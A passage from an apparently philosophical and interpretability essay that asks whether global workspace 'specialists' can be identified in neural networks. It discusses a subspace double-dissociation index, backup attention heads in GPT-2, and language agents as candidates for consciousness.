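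Saha and colleagues look for such separations at three levels. They first try to sort the neurons into groups, then allow rotations that combine neurons into new axes, and finally allow other linear transformations that can also stretch and tilt the axes. To test a pair of subspaces, they remove each in turn and calculate a double dissociation index:

$$\text{index} = \min(a_1, a_2) - \max(b_1, b_2)$$

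Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the drops in accuracy on the task each subspace is supposed to serve, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the unintended drops on the other task. A negative result counts as zero. If the intended drops are 0.4 and 0.3 and the unintended ones are 0.05 and 0.1, the index is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

They applied this test to recurrent networks, which process an input in repeated steps. The networks had been trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with one type of neuron, sorting neurons into groups was enough to separate these tasks, with an index of 0.59. In networks with another type, sorting by each neuron's activity gave an index of 0.00, but rotations raised it to 0.37 and general linear transformations to 0.47. Looking only at single neurons in the second type of network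 would therefore have missed the separation.

Saha and colleagues trained ten networks to judge either the motion or the color of a stimulus. A single direction in each network's activity predicted the strength of the motion well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a learned subspace with 15 of the network's 256 dimensions lowered accuracy on motion by about 39%, to roughly chance, and hardly affected accuracy on color. As with heads, removing too small a unit can make it seem that a function doesn't depend on any particular part of the network.

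The index would also be misleading for the name movers, because it can't be higher than the smaller of the two intended drops. If we measure performance as the share of the preference that remains, removing the name movers causes a drop of 0.11, so their index could hardly exceed 0.11 even if no other task suffered. For the class of eleven heads, the limit would be about 0.51. Compensation can therefore give a real specialist a low score on the index.

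The evidence for language models is less direct. Saha and colleagues trained transformations to separate syntax from meaning in GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models. They tested whether sentences with the same grammar were closest to each other in one subspace and sentences with the same meaning in the other. The subspaces did well on this test, but the motion experiment shows that activity can contain information along a direction without the network depending on that direction. Saha and colleagues didn't measure what the models did worse after removing the subspaces, although their abstract suggests that they did.

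A subspace may be the wrong kind of thing to be a specialist processor. Baars defines a process as a change in a representation and a processor as an organized set of processes. A subspace in one layer of a transformer is part of a representation, and the heads and MLP layers change it. In a recurrent network, the difference between a representation and a processor matters less, because the same subspace takes part in the computation at every step.

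Subspaces could still help with the problem of backup heads. If the name movers and backup heads write the chosen name in the same directions, a researcher could block both groups' contributions by removing those directions late in the model. This would be a more precise test than removing eleven heads, because it would leave the heads' other outputs intact. The test would fail if the heads used different directions, or if a later layer could restore the missing information.

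### Workspace representations and language agents

A representation that many parts of a model can use is a candidate for the theory's workspace, not for one of its specialists. Finding a workspace could still help researchers identify specialists, because they could check which components write to it and which use what others have written. A head that affects the next token without contributing to this exchange might have its own job and still not be a specialist in the theory's sense.

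Some published work treats much larger units than heads as the specialists. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that if global workspace theory is correct, language agents, which combine a language model with parts such as a memory and a planner, may already be conscious or could easily be made so. On this approach, the specialists are whole modules of the agent, and the language model may serve several of them.

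Self-repair inside the language model matters very little at the level of an agent's modules. A planner that works equally well after losing a few heads is a more reliable planner, much as a visual area can tolerate the death of some of its neurons. Whether the modules are distinct is a separate question. If the planner and the module that interprets observations send different instructions to the same language model, they have different roles but share most of their machinery. Damage to the shared model would impair both, so a double dissociation test might not separate them.

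### Are larger units too easy to find?

Treating a group of heads as the specialist, instead of a single head, can become circular. A researcher could remove a head, find that the model compensates, add the compensating heads to the group, and repeat this until removing the group does enough damage. A group of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small would be certain to pass this test, but the result would not be evidence of specialization.

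Saha and colleagues faced a similar worry, since a flexible enough transformation might separate any two functions. In the ten networks that judged motion and color, their learned transformations had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random transformations with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for transformations trained on shuffled answers. In a vision model, the method separated the content of images from their artistic style, but not when the researchers randomized the content and style labels.

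The method also found little or no separation between comparing two stimuli at once and comparing them after a delay, two tasks that share a computation. The best index for this pair was 0.052 in one type of network and zero in the other. These controls are good evidence that the method doesn't find separate functions everywhere.

In global workspace theory, a specialist doesn't need to belong to a single task. Baars's examples include the control of eye movements, which serves reading and many other activities. A part that makes comparisons for several tasks could be an excellent specialist, but a search for subspaces that serve one task and not another would miss it. The same is true of induction heads. Researchers should therefore test for a distinct operation as well as a distinct task.

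The best way to avoid circularity is to group attention heads by what they do in the intact model, and only then ablate the group. On the name task, the three name movers and backup heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 all attend to the indirect object and copy it. These seven heads are a more principled candidate for a name-copying specialist than all eleven, because they are grouped without regard to how they respond to damage. The group could count as a specialist even if removing it didn't destroy the ability. It matters more whether the heads copy selected words in other kinds of text, and whether removing them harms tasks that require copying much more than tasks that don't.
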